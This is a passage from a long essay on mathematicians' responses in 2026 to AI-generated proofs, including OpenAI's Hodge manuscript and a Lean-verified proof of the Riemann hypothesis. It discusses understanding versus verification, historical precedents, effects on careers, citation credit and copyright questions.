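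Aaronson's point about membership also needs a qualification, because AGMAI too had made the request to stop testing advanced problems on closed models, and more than 600 people had replied when it asked mathematicians for their views. But the Association left out the other half of AGMAI's position, that companies should publish the results they already have. The Association also described OpenAI as claiming to derive its legitimacy from AGMAI, whereas OpenAI had written only that it consulted the group and drew on its advice.

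OpenAI said it was working to release the model. If it does, mathematicians could question the model about the proofs and try it on problems they choose. That would address much of the complaint about secrecy, but until then the company has an advantage that no university can match.

### The Leiden Declaration

The critics were appealing to norms that mathematicians had written down before the release in the Leiden Declaration of June 2026, a set of guidelines for using AI ethically and transparently in mathematics. Johnson counted more than 2,300 signatories in mid-June. Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist and historian of computing at Leiden University, co-wrote the declaration. Ochigame expected mathematicians' work to change but not disappear, perhaps with more emphasis on choosing research directions and judging which ideas matter.

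Sizov (2026) writes in *Ворожнеча OpenAI з математиками загострюється* that the declaration contains recommendations for mathematicians, institutions and policymakers. OpenAI is therefore not the most obvious audience, and the recommendations are not binding. But the company was publishing research, so it is reasonable to compare the release with the declaration's recommendations for researchers.

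Its first request is that people who use AI verify their results. OpenAI did this well for the 42% of problems with complete Lean proofs, and its researchers reviewed the work on the zeta function. When it appeared, the Hodge proof had neither a Lean version nor such a review, so it did not meet this standard.

The declaration also calls for proper citation of earlier work, which was uneven in OpenAI's release. Sauer recognised two familiar papers in the solutions, while Moshkovitz found many irrelevant references in the Unique Games manuscript. OpenAI implicitly accepted the criticism when it promised better citations in future releases. The Hodge manuscript seems to be among the better ones in this respect, since it presents its reduction to classes of degree 4 as an improvement on earlier work.

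Only the ten results with published prompts and summaries came close to meeting the standard for transparency. OpenAI's averages for the whole collection give little information about the Hodge proof, which did not come from the usual procedure.

According to Sizov's summary, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which 25 Fields medallists wrote in September, argued that hasty announcements leave no time to write proofs up properly, identify the new ideas and cite earlier work. It also argued that ideas from AI never fully come to life unless mathematicians develop them and pass them on. Hairer explains that OpenAI's response to the letter led to the creation of AGMAI. The letter therefore had some influence on the October release, although OpenAI followed only part of the resulting advice.

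### Changes by the end of the month

OpenAI changed its approach on 26 October, when it announced three more results in mathematics, computer science and physics. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described such manuscripts as "raw research data" that people still have to turn into scientific understanding. The company had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organise groups to study the new results. On their advice, it used a different release strategy for each result.

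This was a partial concession to the critics. OpenAI now agreed that a manuscript from its model was not finished scholarship, and it gave readers people to work with. But it was easier to find shepherds for three results than for 372, and OpenAI had announced no such groups when it published the Hodge proof.

Mathematicians were also making their own plans. In late October, 32 people from universities, government and industry met for two days at Harvard, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Recommendations from the Harvard CMSA summit on Math and AI* (2026). They split into five working groups, including one on how to evaluate and publish research and another on how universities should work with AI companies.

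## Dongryul Kim and proofs that no one may understand

On 28 November 2026 the Financial Times reported that mathematicians were struggling to understand proofs found by AI. According to Век's summary, Dongryul Kim's remark in the article about not knowing whether anyone understood the proof referred to OpenAI's Hodge theorem. In its reports of 26 and 28 November, NPR referred to a "hypothesis", so those reports are probably about the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge had proved with Anthropic's model Claude a week earlier. The complaint is similar in both cases, but only the Riemann proof has a complete Lean version.

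### Kim and the Hodge proof

Kim (2026) lists number theory and algebraic geometry as primary interests on a personal website, in particular the $p$-adic geometric objects that appear in the Langlands program, a network of conjectures connecting number theory with highly symmetric functions. In April 2026, Kim was a fifth-year doctoral student at Stanford and planned to move to Imperial College London in September.

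Several of Kim's recent papers are about Shimura varieties, whose points often correspond to abelian varieties with extra structure. The ball quotients in OpenAI's proof are two-dimensional Shimura varieties, and the proof works with them modulo a prime, which is close to Kim's subject.

Век mentions that the result affects Kim's work but doesn't explain how. One likely connection is a 1987 conjecture by Robert Langlands and Michael Rapoport that describes the points of a Shimura variety over finite fields. For some Shimura varieties, they derived it from three unproved statements: the Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties, and the Tate conjecture and the Hodge standard conjecture for abelian varieties over finite fields. OpenAI's theorem is the first of these, and Milne proved that it implies the other two. OpenAI's proof, if correct, would therefore complete the original derivation,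 though Mark Kisin has already proved a version of the conjecture for many Shimura varieties without these assumptions.

Kim is therefore better placed than most to judge part of the proof. But the remark is one person's impression, and someone may have worked through the manuscript without saying so.

Kim was talking about understanding and did not point to an error. But without a Lean version, people can find out whether the Hodge proof is correct only by following it. Until they do, a careful author who needs the theorem can state results as conditional on it, as number theorists did for decades with results that depended on the Riemann hypothesis.

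### The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge announced the Riemann proof on 20 November in a four-page note. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes Alpöge as a number theorist and junior fellow at Harvard who now works at Anthropic, and points out that there was no paper, only Lean source code. *AI is turning math into a science* (Cutts, 2026) reports that an AI-generated draft ran to 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge considered it "slop" and chose not to publish it.

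According to Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the code has 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. It proves the Riemann hypothesis and the corresponding statement for Dirichlet $L$-functions, using only Lean's three standard axioms. By 21 November, Rubinstein had compiled every file and run the proof through two independently written checkers, which found no errors. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also ran checks.

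Alpöge did not claim to understand the whole argument. McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026) quotes Alpöge's admission that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge planned to study the argument, explain it and write it up properly, and expected it to become much shorter.

It did so within five days. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a new Lean proof of the same five theorems. The compact edition, which is easier to check by computer, has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, and passed Rubinstein's checks the next day. A readable edition is about four times as long as the compact one because it includes the extra names, comments and intermediate steps that people often need.

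The checks did not satisfy everyone. McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". The Clay Mathematics Institute also requires more than a certificate: it considers a proof for the prize only after journal publication, a wait of at least two years and broad acceptance by mathematicians, according to The Korea Daily's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

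### Which part people can explain

Buzzard's remark is true of only part of the proof. The overall strategy is clear enough to describe. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide to the Lean code, divides the strategy into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that derive the theorem from it.

The estimate is about sums over prime powers. Let $\Lambda(n)$ be $\log p$ if $n$ is a power of a prime $p$, and 0 otherwise. Define

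$$G(y) = \sum_{n\le y}\Lambda(n)\Big(\frac{y}{n}-1\Big) - y\log y + (1+\gamma)\,y,$$

where $\gamma \approx 0.577$ is Euler's constant. A classical calculation expresses the same quantity through the nontrivial zeros $\rho$ of the zeta function:

$$G(y) = \log 2\pi + \sum_\rho \frac{y^\rho}{\rho(1-\rho)} + (\text{a term that tends to } 0).$$

Each pair of conjugate zeros adds a wave to $G$, and the real part of the zeros determines how fast the wave grows. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, all the real parts are $1/2$, and the waves together never exceed about $0.046\sqrt y$. For $y=10$, this bound is about 0.146. The sum over prime powers gives $G(10)\approx 1.861$, which differs from $\log 2\pi\approx 1.838$ by 0.023.

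A zero with real part 0.6 would produce a wave that grows like $y^{0.6}$ and eventually exceeds any bound close to $\sqrt y$. Since a wave goes up as well as down, an upper bound on $G$ is enough. The proof gives an upper bound of $x^{1/2+9\varepsilon}$, with $\varepsilon$ arbitrarily small, for positive combinations of such sums. The bound holds on stretches from $Y$ to $Y^{3/2}$ for arbitrarily large $Y$. This rules out every zero with real part above $1/2$, and the symmetry of the zeta function rules out those below.

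The hard part is proving the upper bound. For numbers of size $x$, the proof combines results about Galois symmetries with chains of about $\sqrt x$ theta lifts, which turn functions with one group of symmetries into functions with another.

The explanations written for people do not prove this bound. Rubinstein's 265-page draft, written with the help of three AI systems, derives the Riemann hypothesis from such an inequality, but reduces the inequality to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a shorter derivation from a different average over primes, but also leaves the key arithmetic bound unproved. The Lean proof establishes the bound, so these gaps are only in the exposition, whereas a similar gap in the Hodge manuscript would leave the theorem unproved.

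People are working quickly to close these gaps. On 1 December, eleven days after the announcement, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

### Truth, steps and reasons

A person can know that a theorem is true without having followed its proof, and can follow every step of a proof without seeing why the theorem holds. For example, the sum of the first $n$ odd numbers is $n^2$. Someone can learn this from a textbook without reading a proof. A student can verify it by checking that $n^2+(2n+1)=(n+1)^2$, which shows that adding the next odd number to $n^2$ gives the next square. The reason is easier to see by arranging $n^2$ coins in a square and adding an L-shaped border of $2n+1$ coins, which makes the next larger square.

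In a July interview with Fortune (2026), Buzzard described this kind of understanding as making a result "fit in your brain" so well that you could regenerate it from the idea. If someone claims that 131 times 137 is four million, for example, he can reject the answer without calculating, because the product of two odd numbers is never even.

Philosophers have not agreed on what it means to understand a proof. An essay in Boston Review lists several recent proposals, including reconstructing the plan behind a proof and having the abilities needed to reason successfully. The choice of definition matters for the Riemann proof because several people can already describe its plan, but far fewer could prove the upper bound themselves or adapt the method to a new problem. It also matters for the Hodge proof, since the published survey describes a plan whose steps nobody has publicly confirmed.

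Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede make the most direct case against uncomprehended proofs in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (2026). They argue that a proof must be intelligible and shareable as well as formally valid. They think a proof matters because it lets people see for themselves that a theorem is true. They concede that ordinary proofs have gaps and small mistakes, but say public discussion among experts is the way to find them.

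They are right that a certificate does not convey ideas. Their point about relying on others is weaker, because anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the Lean check with scripts that Rubinstein published. Anyone who does this has to trust the checking software and the formal statement, but not Alpöge, Anthropic or a referee. Mathematicians who use a long theorem from another field usually have to trust more people than that.

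"Empty" also goes too far, because knowing that a statement is true can be useful by itself. In 1976 Gary Miller found a fast test for prime numbers whose correctness depended on the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The test uses various numbers, called bases, to check a condition that every prime satisfies. Eric Bach later showed that, under the hypothesis, every composite number $n$ fails for some base below $2(\log n)^2$. For a 100-digit number, that means trying at most about 106,000 bases. Miller's test now has an unconditional guarantee, as some other tests already did, and programmers can use it without knowing anything about theta lifts.

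OpenAI's Hodge theorem would be useful in the same way. Milne's deduction of the Tate conjecture depends only on the theorem's statement, not on how it was proved. But nobody can yet rely on that statement as safely as on the Riemann hypothesis.

Cutts writes that mathematicians have until now been both the telescope and the astronomer, and argues that AI is separating the two roles. The comparison explains why a result can arrive before its explanation, as an observation can in astronomy. It fits less well in that a Lean proof contains a complete argument, which people and programs can rework, as Sernau did, while a picture of a new star doesn't show why the star shines.

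### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians had this argument once before, in the 1970s, over the four-colour theorem. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any map so that countries sharing a border have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer calculation far too long to check by hand.

The basic idea is easy to follow. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take one with as few countries as possible. Replace each country by a point, join neighbouring countries by lines, and add lines until every region is a triangle. If $d(v)$ is the number of lines at the point $v$, then Euler's formula gives

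$$\sum_v \big(6-d(v)\big) = 12.$$

Some point must therefore have at most five neighbours. If it has three or fewer, one can remove it, colour the smaller map with four colours and put the point back with a colour that none of its neighbours has. This contradicts the assumption that the map needs five colours.

In 1879 Alfred Kempe found a way to recolour the map when the point has four neighbours, and gave a similar argument for five. Mathematicians accepted the proof for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a mistake in the argument for five neighbours. Appel and Haken replaced that case with a list of well over a thousand larger arrangements of points. They showed that every such map contains at least one arrangement on the list, and the computer checked that none can occur in a smallest counterexample.

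Kempe's short proof of the four color theorem seemed to explain why the theorem was true, but it was wrong. The later computer-assisted proof was correct, though it explained little about why all the cases work out. People can feel they understand a proof that is wrong, which is a reason to want a Lean version of the Hodge proof even if specialists come to find it convincing.

William Thurston discussed the controversy in a 1994 essay, *On proof and progress in mathematics*. He thought people had little doubt that the theorem was true or the proof correct, but objected because they also wanted to understand the proof. He thought mathematicians should ask how they advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only one part of this.

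The later history gives limited support to those who expect explanations to follow. Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas published a simpler proof in 1997 with 633 arrangements, but it still needs a computer. Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in 2005. Both proofs made the theorem more secure and the argument better organised, but neither replaced the case analysis with a single idea that a person could hold in mind.

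### The classification of finite simple groups

A proof written entirely by people can also be too long for one person. A finite simple group is a finite group that doesn't break down into smaller ones, much as a prime number doesn't factor into smaller numbers. By the classification theorem, every such group either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. The largest exception, the Monster, has about $8\times10^{53}$ elements.

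The original proof takes up more than 10,000 pages in hundreds of papers by about a hundred authors. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that it was complete, but the part about quasithin groups was not. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap in 2004 with two volumes of about 1,200 pages. For twenty years, experts understood the strategy and widely used the theorem, although the published proof was incomplete.

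This experience supports relying on a theorem that no single person has read in full. For example, mathematicians know that two elements can generate any finite simple group because they checked the groups on the classification's list, and they can use that fact without rereading the classification.

But the classification was more understandable than a proof without human authors. The people who had written each part understood it, could answer questions about it and had taught their students the methods. Kim's doubt about the Hodge proof is more serious, because it is possible that nobody understands even its most important parts.

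The classification also shows that someone can follow a proof and still not know why parts of the result are true. If this is a flaw, human proofs had it long before AI. The classification reaches the 26 sporadic groups by eliminating everything else, and gives no simple reason why there are 26.

### Losing interest in a solved problem

Thurston also cared about understanding because of personal experience. In the 1970s he proved a series of strong theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers like the pages of a book. Within a few years most people had left the subject, and some advisers told students to avoid it because Thurston was solving everything.

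Thurston thought there was more to do in the subject. His papers recorded the theorems in the usual way but made it hard for others to learn the thinking behind them, and colleagues had less reason to work on questions they expected someone else to answer. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into lectures, notes and methods that others could use, and that subject grew.

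This is the best argument that a proof no one understands can be harmful as well as incomplete. It also supports Kra's warning about publishing hundreds of solutions at once. The risk is probably lower for the Hodge result. Most of the conjecture is still open, so specialists have a strong reason to find out whether the new method works for other varieties.

Thurston's evidence suggests that the remedy is to put more work into explanation. McBurnett quotes a similar proposal from Terence Tao's lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. Tao wanted mathematicians to give less credit for solving a problem first and more for digesting proofs, which includes refereeing, exposition and finding a result's "right proof rather than its first proof". Robin Zhang, a number theorist in France, told The Korea Daily that finding one's own proof remains a mathematician's job even if AI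 supplies the answer.

### Understanding can come later

People can quickly come to understand a proof produced by AI. In early November 2026, a research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computers. Scott Aaronson, who had proposed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, reported the same month that the proof had a Lean certificate and that human experts had gone through and understood it.

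The conjecture is about polynomials in many variables, where each variable is $+1$ or $-1$ and the polynomial's value always lies between 0 and 1. It states that if such a polynomial has low degree and is not almost constant, then at least one variable has a noticeable effect on its value. The guaranteed size of this effect depends on the degree and on how much the value varies, but not on the number of variables.

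This applies directly to computing because when a quantum algorithm reads its input $T$ times, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most $2T$ in the input. A classical algorithm can read the variable with the greatest effect, put its value into the polynomial and repeat until the result is almost constant. On most inputs, this estimates the quantum algorithm's probability of answering "yes" without needing exponentially more reads than the quantum algorithm.

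The case refutes the idea that AI proofs are in principle beyond human understanding, but it does not show how long any particular proof will take to understand. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture has a short statement about polynomials, while the Hodge proof combines several distant subjects. The Riemann proof draws on an even wider range of mathematics, and its full argument was still unexplained in early December.

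## Jobs, credit and intellectual property

Young mathematicians usually get academic jobs by publishing new theorems under their own names. AI can now produce such theorems with little effort, and it is often unclear whose names belong on them. People therefore tend to raise worries about jobs, credit and ownership together, but most claims about jobs are still forecasts, while the arguments about credit and ownership mostly concern existing manuscripts.

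### Fears about careers

*Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed graduate students and postdocs from 17 September to 8 October. It received 268 responses, about 85% from graduate students and most from the United States. Of the 266 people who answered a question about their plans, 69.9% had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. Almost all respondents replied before the October release.

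This figure describes only the people who responded to the survey. The three organisers, who are at MIT, asked colleagues elsewhere to pass the form on, and people who worried about AI may have been more likely to fill it in. The question was also about a change in the probability of staying, so someone whose chance fell from 90% to 80% counted the same as someone who had decided to leave. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) nevertheless applies the result to young mathematicians in general. It also reports that 76.3% of respondents expected academic posts to be harder to get.

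Many of the written answers are about money. One respondent imagined a university administrator choosing between $2,000 worth of AI use for a professor and $40,000 a year for a postdoc. Figures from the October release give a rough idea of what the $2,000 would buy. Leech and colleagues estimate that an average attempt costs $100–1,000, so the professor could make 2 to 20 attempts. At OpenAI's success rate of 9.3%, those would produce about 0.2 to 2 results on average. Few postdocs solve two well-known open problems in a year, so an administrator who counted only theorems might well choose the AI, but a postdoc also teaches, talks to students and understands the theorems.

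Established mathematicians have given similar warnings. In *A Response to “Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?”*, which the blog Proofs and Prompts published in 2026, Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut urged colleagues with permanent jobs to read an anonymous PhD student's post because many students think the same way. The Straits Times reports that experts expect the upheaval to affect graduate students most. A mathematician quoted in *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) predicted that without adaptation "there's just no more math in 50 years".

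Tristan Buckmaster made the harshest statement. According to The Korea Daily, he said on 8 October that the mass release had ruined young mathematicians' careers and destroyed their research plans. The claim about careers was premature, since no hiring committee could have reacted within two days. The claim about research plans is easier to believe, because anyone writing a thesis on one of the roughly 234 problems that OpenAI described as fully solved needed a new plan that week.

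### What has changed so far

Some survey respondents described things that had already happened, though their reports are anonymous and unverified. One had dropped at least two projects for fear that AI would solve the problems first. The same person had been stuck on another project for several weeks because a relevant AI-generated paper was unreadable and none of its human authors could clarify it much. Another respondent said collaborators had lost papers when AI produced the same results.

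Some respondents had become more secretive. One was afraid to talk about ongoing work, and another thought it was no longer safe to mention open problems or future directions in a paper. In one case, a visiting graduate student heard a research group present unfinished work and then sent its leader an AI-generated proof of one of the problems. The group had agreed to work on that problem without much help from AI.

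AI had helped others understand papers without waiting for a meeting with their adviser, find known results in very long textbooks and spot mistakes in their writing. One found it at least as helpful as an adviser. Another got more done than before but had become more pessimistic, and expected AI to overtake people within a year, even at formulating problems and seeing how the parts of a project fit together.

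Neither the survey nor these news reports give figures for PhD admissions, academic posts or grants in 2026, so they cannot show that AI has reduced any of them. The October release is also too recent to have had much effect on such figures. Proofs and Prompts published Lozano-Robledo's reply in a series for people about to apply for PhD and postdoc positions, most of whom would start in autumn 2027. A fall in US grants would also be hard to attribute to AI, because the federal government had already cancelled or suspended many research grants in 2025 for other reasons.

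### The case that the work will shift

In their essay *Mathematics of the Future*, published the day before the October release, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) argue that AI will change mathematicians' work without making them obsolete. In their view, the profession has an "ownership culture" that rewards being first and publishing many papers. They want it to value understanding, judgment and communication instead. Mathematicians would choose research directions, interpret what AI produces, repair errors in the existing literature and write better explanations.

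The proposal has consequences for hiring. If a candidate may have got a theorem from an AI model in an hour, a list of papers is weaker evidence of the candidate's ability. Etingof and Gerovitch would rely more on talks, discussions, oral examinations and mentoring, where candidates have to answer questions on the spot. Bryna Kra also called for changes to doctoral training, hiring and publication criteria. According to The Korea Daily, she told the South Korean newspaper JoongAng Ilbo that mathematicians could become more important because society needs people who understand complex systems and can help make AI safe.

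Explaining the Hodge proof alone could occupy specialists in several subjects, but this work will not create jobs unless somebody pays for them. The workshops and conferences that OpenAI has promised to fund could help people understand particular results, but they would not replace permanent posts.

Some young mathematicians also don't want the new job. One survey respondent thought it would be unpleasant to do nothing but digest and communicate AI's results, and another might leave rather than do a "maximum AI" version of mathematics. Others were relieved, including one who hoped that AI would end the pressure to publish constantly and that good teaching and exposition would count for more.

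Training is a harder problem, because people learn to judge and explain proofs partly by struggling with their own, and beginners need problems that are easy enough to solve. One respondent's first paper was a simple but tedious calculation that an older student needed. AI could do it now, but the respondent learned a lot from it, and the older student became a mentor who helped throughout the PhD. The respondent advised continuing to give students such projects. That is possible only if universities and journals value the work for what the student learns, since AI could produce the result itself with little effort.

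The debate continued in late November, when Kra and Buckmaster took part in a discussion at MIT. *Following the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future* (Chu, 2026) reports that it covered opportunities both for mathematicians who embrace AI and for "AI vegans", who do without it.

### How AI proofs use published work

DePue, in *Cited by AGI*, counted 16,576 references in OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, about 23 each, to works by 9,399 human authors. James Milne has 92 citations and Pierre Deligne has 78. Both proved theorems central to the background of the Hodge proof, though Milne's citations are spread over 35 result families and Deligne's over 27.

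These citation counts are a poor measure of who contributed what. Ewain Gwynne's 58 citations come from only two families, while Terence Tao's 103 come from 36. The counts also give a paper that supplied the main idea the same weight as one that supplied a definition, and they omit papers that the model used without citing.

Missing citations are a particular risk with language models. Training adjusts billions of numbers in a model so that it predicts text, which can leave it able to use a technique without any record of which paper the technique came from. The model can search the literature for the source later but may not find it. The literature search that AGMAI requested before publication would catch some of these cases. Mathematicians, too, must cite an earlier paper that they discover only afterwards, because priority depends on who published first.

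People forget their sources too, but a colleague can ask them about it. The complaint predated the October release. Howlett reported in August, in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, that some mathematicians were unhappy with how OpenAI had handled its ten earlier results.

### Alexander Dunn's techniques

The quasi-Riemann proof uses techniques that Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech and Maksym Radziwiłł developed for a different problem, according to Georgia Tech's *Dunn’s Research Contributes to OpenAI’s Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis*. The problem goes back to Ernst Kummer, who studied cubic Gauss sums in the 1840s. For a prime $p$ that leaves remainder 1 on division by 3, the sum is

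$$\sum_{n=0}^{p-1}\cos\frac{2\pi n^3}{p} = 2\sqrt p\,\cos\theta_p$$

for some angle $\theta_p$ between 0 and $\pi$. Take $p=7$. The cubes of $0,1,\dots,6$ leave remainders 0, 1, 1, 6, 1, 6 and 6, so the sum is $1+6\cos(2\pi/7)\approx 4.74$. The largest possible value is $2\sqrt7\approx5.29$.

Kummer computed the sum for the 45 such primes below 500. If the angles were spread evenly, about 15 of the sums would be more than half the maximum, but Kummer found 24. In 1979 Roger Heath-Brown and Samuel Patterson proved that the angles do become evenly spread as the primes grow, so Kummer's pattern fades. But Patterson had predicted that a slight bias towards positive values would always remain. Dunn and Radziwiłł proved this in 2021, assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis.

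Cubic Gauss sums also appear in OpenAI's argument after it absorbs the Möbius function, so tools for Kummer's problem could help there. Dunn found this use of them "unexpected". He believed the human-edited manuscript with the bound $11/12$ was correct, and he was reviewing the proof and its sources with other mathematicians. On 23 October, he thought it was too early to say whether OpenAI's method would help with the full Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge announced a proof of the hypothesis four weeks later.

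Georgia Tech does not describe how the manuscript cites Dunn and Radziwiłł, and Dunn does not complain about credit in the article. In this case, the right people received credit. Such recognition can matter a great deal to an assistant professor like Dunn, and his head of department publicly praised him for choosing an unusual research direction early in his career.

But Dunn's case is unusually favourable. The theorem was famous, and specialists read the proof closely enough to recognise the tools. A young mathematician whose lemma supports a less prominent result may never learn that it was used. Proofs and Prompts published Roman Sauer's account of finding his own trick in two of OpenAI's solutions, but Sauer had to recognise it himself.

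### Who should be the author

OpenAI lists itself as the author of the October announcement and, as Henry Wilton complained, credited no individuals with the manuscripts. Under the custom AGMAI described, an author must be able to take responsibility for a paper, which rules out both the model and employees who do not understand the proofs.

Naming human authors does not solve the problem by itself. The unreadable paper that delayed one survey respondent had human authors. Another had published a couple of papers that were essentially write-ups of proofs that AI had found, and considered them good for a CV but nothing to be proud of. A third suspected colleagues were not honest about how much they used AI.

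It is better to separate the discovery of a proof from its explanation. A paper can credit OpenAI's model with a theorem and still have human authors who have checked and rewritten the argument and can answer questions about it. Lei and Ren did something similar when they published a simplified version of the Navier–Stokes proof under their own names. If someone does this for the Hodge proof, readers will have a person to ask, and the author will have a paper that shows they understand the argument.

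Until then, OpenAI has to answer for errors in the Hodge manuscript because nobody else has accepted responsibility for it. The company can do part of an author's job, since it withdrew three flawed manuscripts within a day. But Lekili and Sheridan, rather than the company's unnamed authors, publicly explained in detail what had gone wrong.

### Published papers as training data

US copyright protects an author's words but not the ideas they express. In *Baker v. Selden* (1879), the Supreme Court ruled that the copyright on a book explaining a new bookkeeping system covered the book but not the system, which anyone could use. The Copyright Act of 1976 likewise excludes any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery". Nobody can therefore hold copyright in a theorem or a method of proof. Dunn and Radziwiłł could object on copyright grounds if someone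 reprinted their article without permission, but not if a person or a model used their technique.

OpenAI's manuscripts do not infringe copyright if they describe published methods in new words, even if they fail to cite the source. Journals and universities may penalize a missing citation as a breach of academic norms, but copyright courts normally do not.

Training is a separate issue because it involves copying whole texts. The Association for Human Mathematics pointed out that OpenAI was facing copyright lawsuits when it published the manuscripts. Newspapers and book authors brought the best-known suits, which are not about mathematics. The main legal question is whether training counts as fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission.

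Two federal judges in California ruled in June 2025 on whether training AI models on copyrighted books is fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup ruled that the training was fair use but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to settle for $1.5 billion. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had presented too little evidence of harm, but he thought that training without permission would often be illegal if the model's output flooded the market for the originals.

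Mathematicians would find it hard to use that argument. They are rarely paid for research papers, and many sign their copyright over to the journal's publisher, who would then receive any damages. One survey respondent wanted preprints to be free for everyone to read but not for companies to use in training. An open licence can require people who reuse a text to name the author, but if training is fair use, companies don't need the licence and aren't bound by that condition.

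### Unpublished ideas

Buckmaster's suspicion about the Navier–Stokes proof is more serious for working mathematicians because it concerns unpublished ideas. He asked whether private material from Codex had contributed to the proof, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The Korea Daily mentions drafts that he entered into ChatGPT. OpenAI denies that his inputs influenced the solution.

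Copyright would not help Buckmaster much even if the suspicion were correct, because it does not protect the ideas in a draft. Buckmaster would have to rely on a contract or trade secret law. OpenAI's 2025 policy allowed it to train on conversations from individual ChatGPT accounts unless the user opted out, but excluded business accounts by default. A mathematician who used an individual account and did not opt out had therefore allowed training, which would weaken a legal claim. Most mathematicians would still consider it wrong to use a colleague's unpublished idea without asking.

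### Who owns the October papers

The 2025 ruling in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* suggests that nobody owns the US copyright in most of the October manuscripts. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, had tried to register a picture made by an AI system he called the Creativity Machine. He listed the machine as the only author and himself as the owner. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal on 18 March 2025 because a protected work must have a human author. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026.

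A company can be the legal author of what its employees write, but the court held that this rule, too, applies only if a human created the work. OpenAI therefore does not get a copyright just by naming itself as the author.

The court did not decide how much a person must contribute, because Thaler had given up the argument that he himself was the author. In a January 2025 report, the Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone generally do not give a person enough control over the result, but that people can own the parts they write, select or edit creatively. Most of the October manuscripts came from a single prompt, so they probably have no copyright. In the human-edited quasi-Riemann companion, though, the editors' own wording may be protected.

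OpenAI's announcement mentions rules for citing and revising the manuscripts but no licence. Under its terms for ordinary customers, users own what the models write for them, as far as the law allows. Those terms don't settle who owns these manuscripts, because OpenAI used the model itself.

The licence matters mainly for copying OpenAI's wording or code, and only where a human contribution gives the company some copyright to license. Anyone may use the Hodge theorem, teach the proof or write a new version of it, because no licence can restrict the mathematics.

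AGMAI asks companies to follow the usual standards for formal proofs, which include a copyright notice at the top of each Lean file. In Mathlib, the notice names a copyright holder, a licence and the authors. This is awkward if an AI model wrote the whole file, because there may be no copyright and no human author.

### Control of the model

OpenAI has much stronger control over the model than over the model's proofs. Everyone can read the Hodge manuscript, but only OpenAI can use the model that wrote it to prove something else. Copyright law does not require a company to share its software, and OpenAI can keep the model secret for as long as it likes.

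Even if OpenAI releases the model, as it says it intends to, access would depend on the price. Of 181 survey respondents who used a paid AI subscription, 62% paid at least part of the cost themselves, and 23% had access through a department or university. Brandenberger and colleagues found that unequal access to computing power was one of the few concerns shared by respondents with very different opinions of AI. One respondent feared that, if hiring criteria stay the same, the job market will become a struggle between people who can afford the most powerful models and people who can't.
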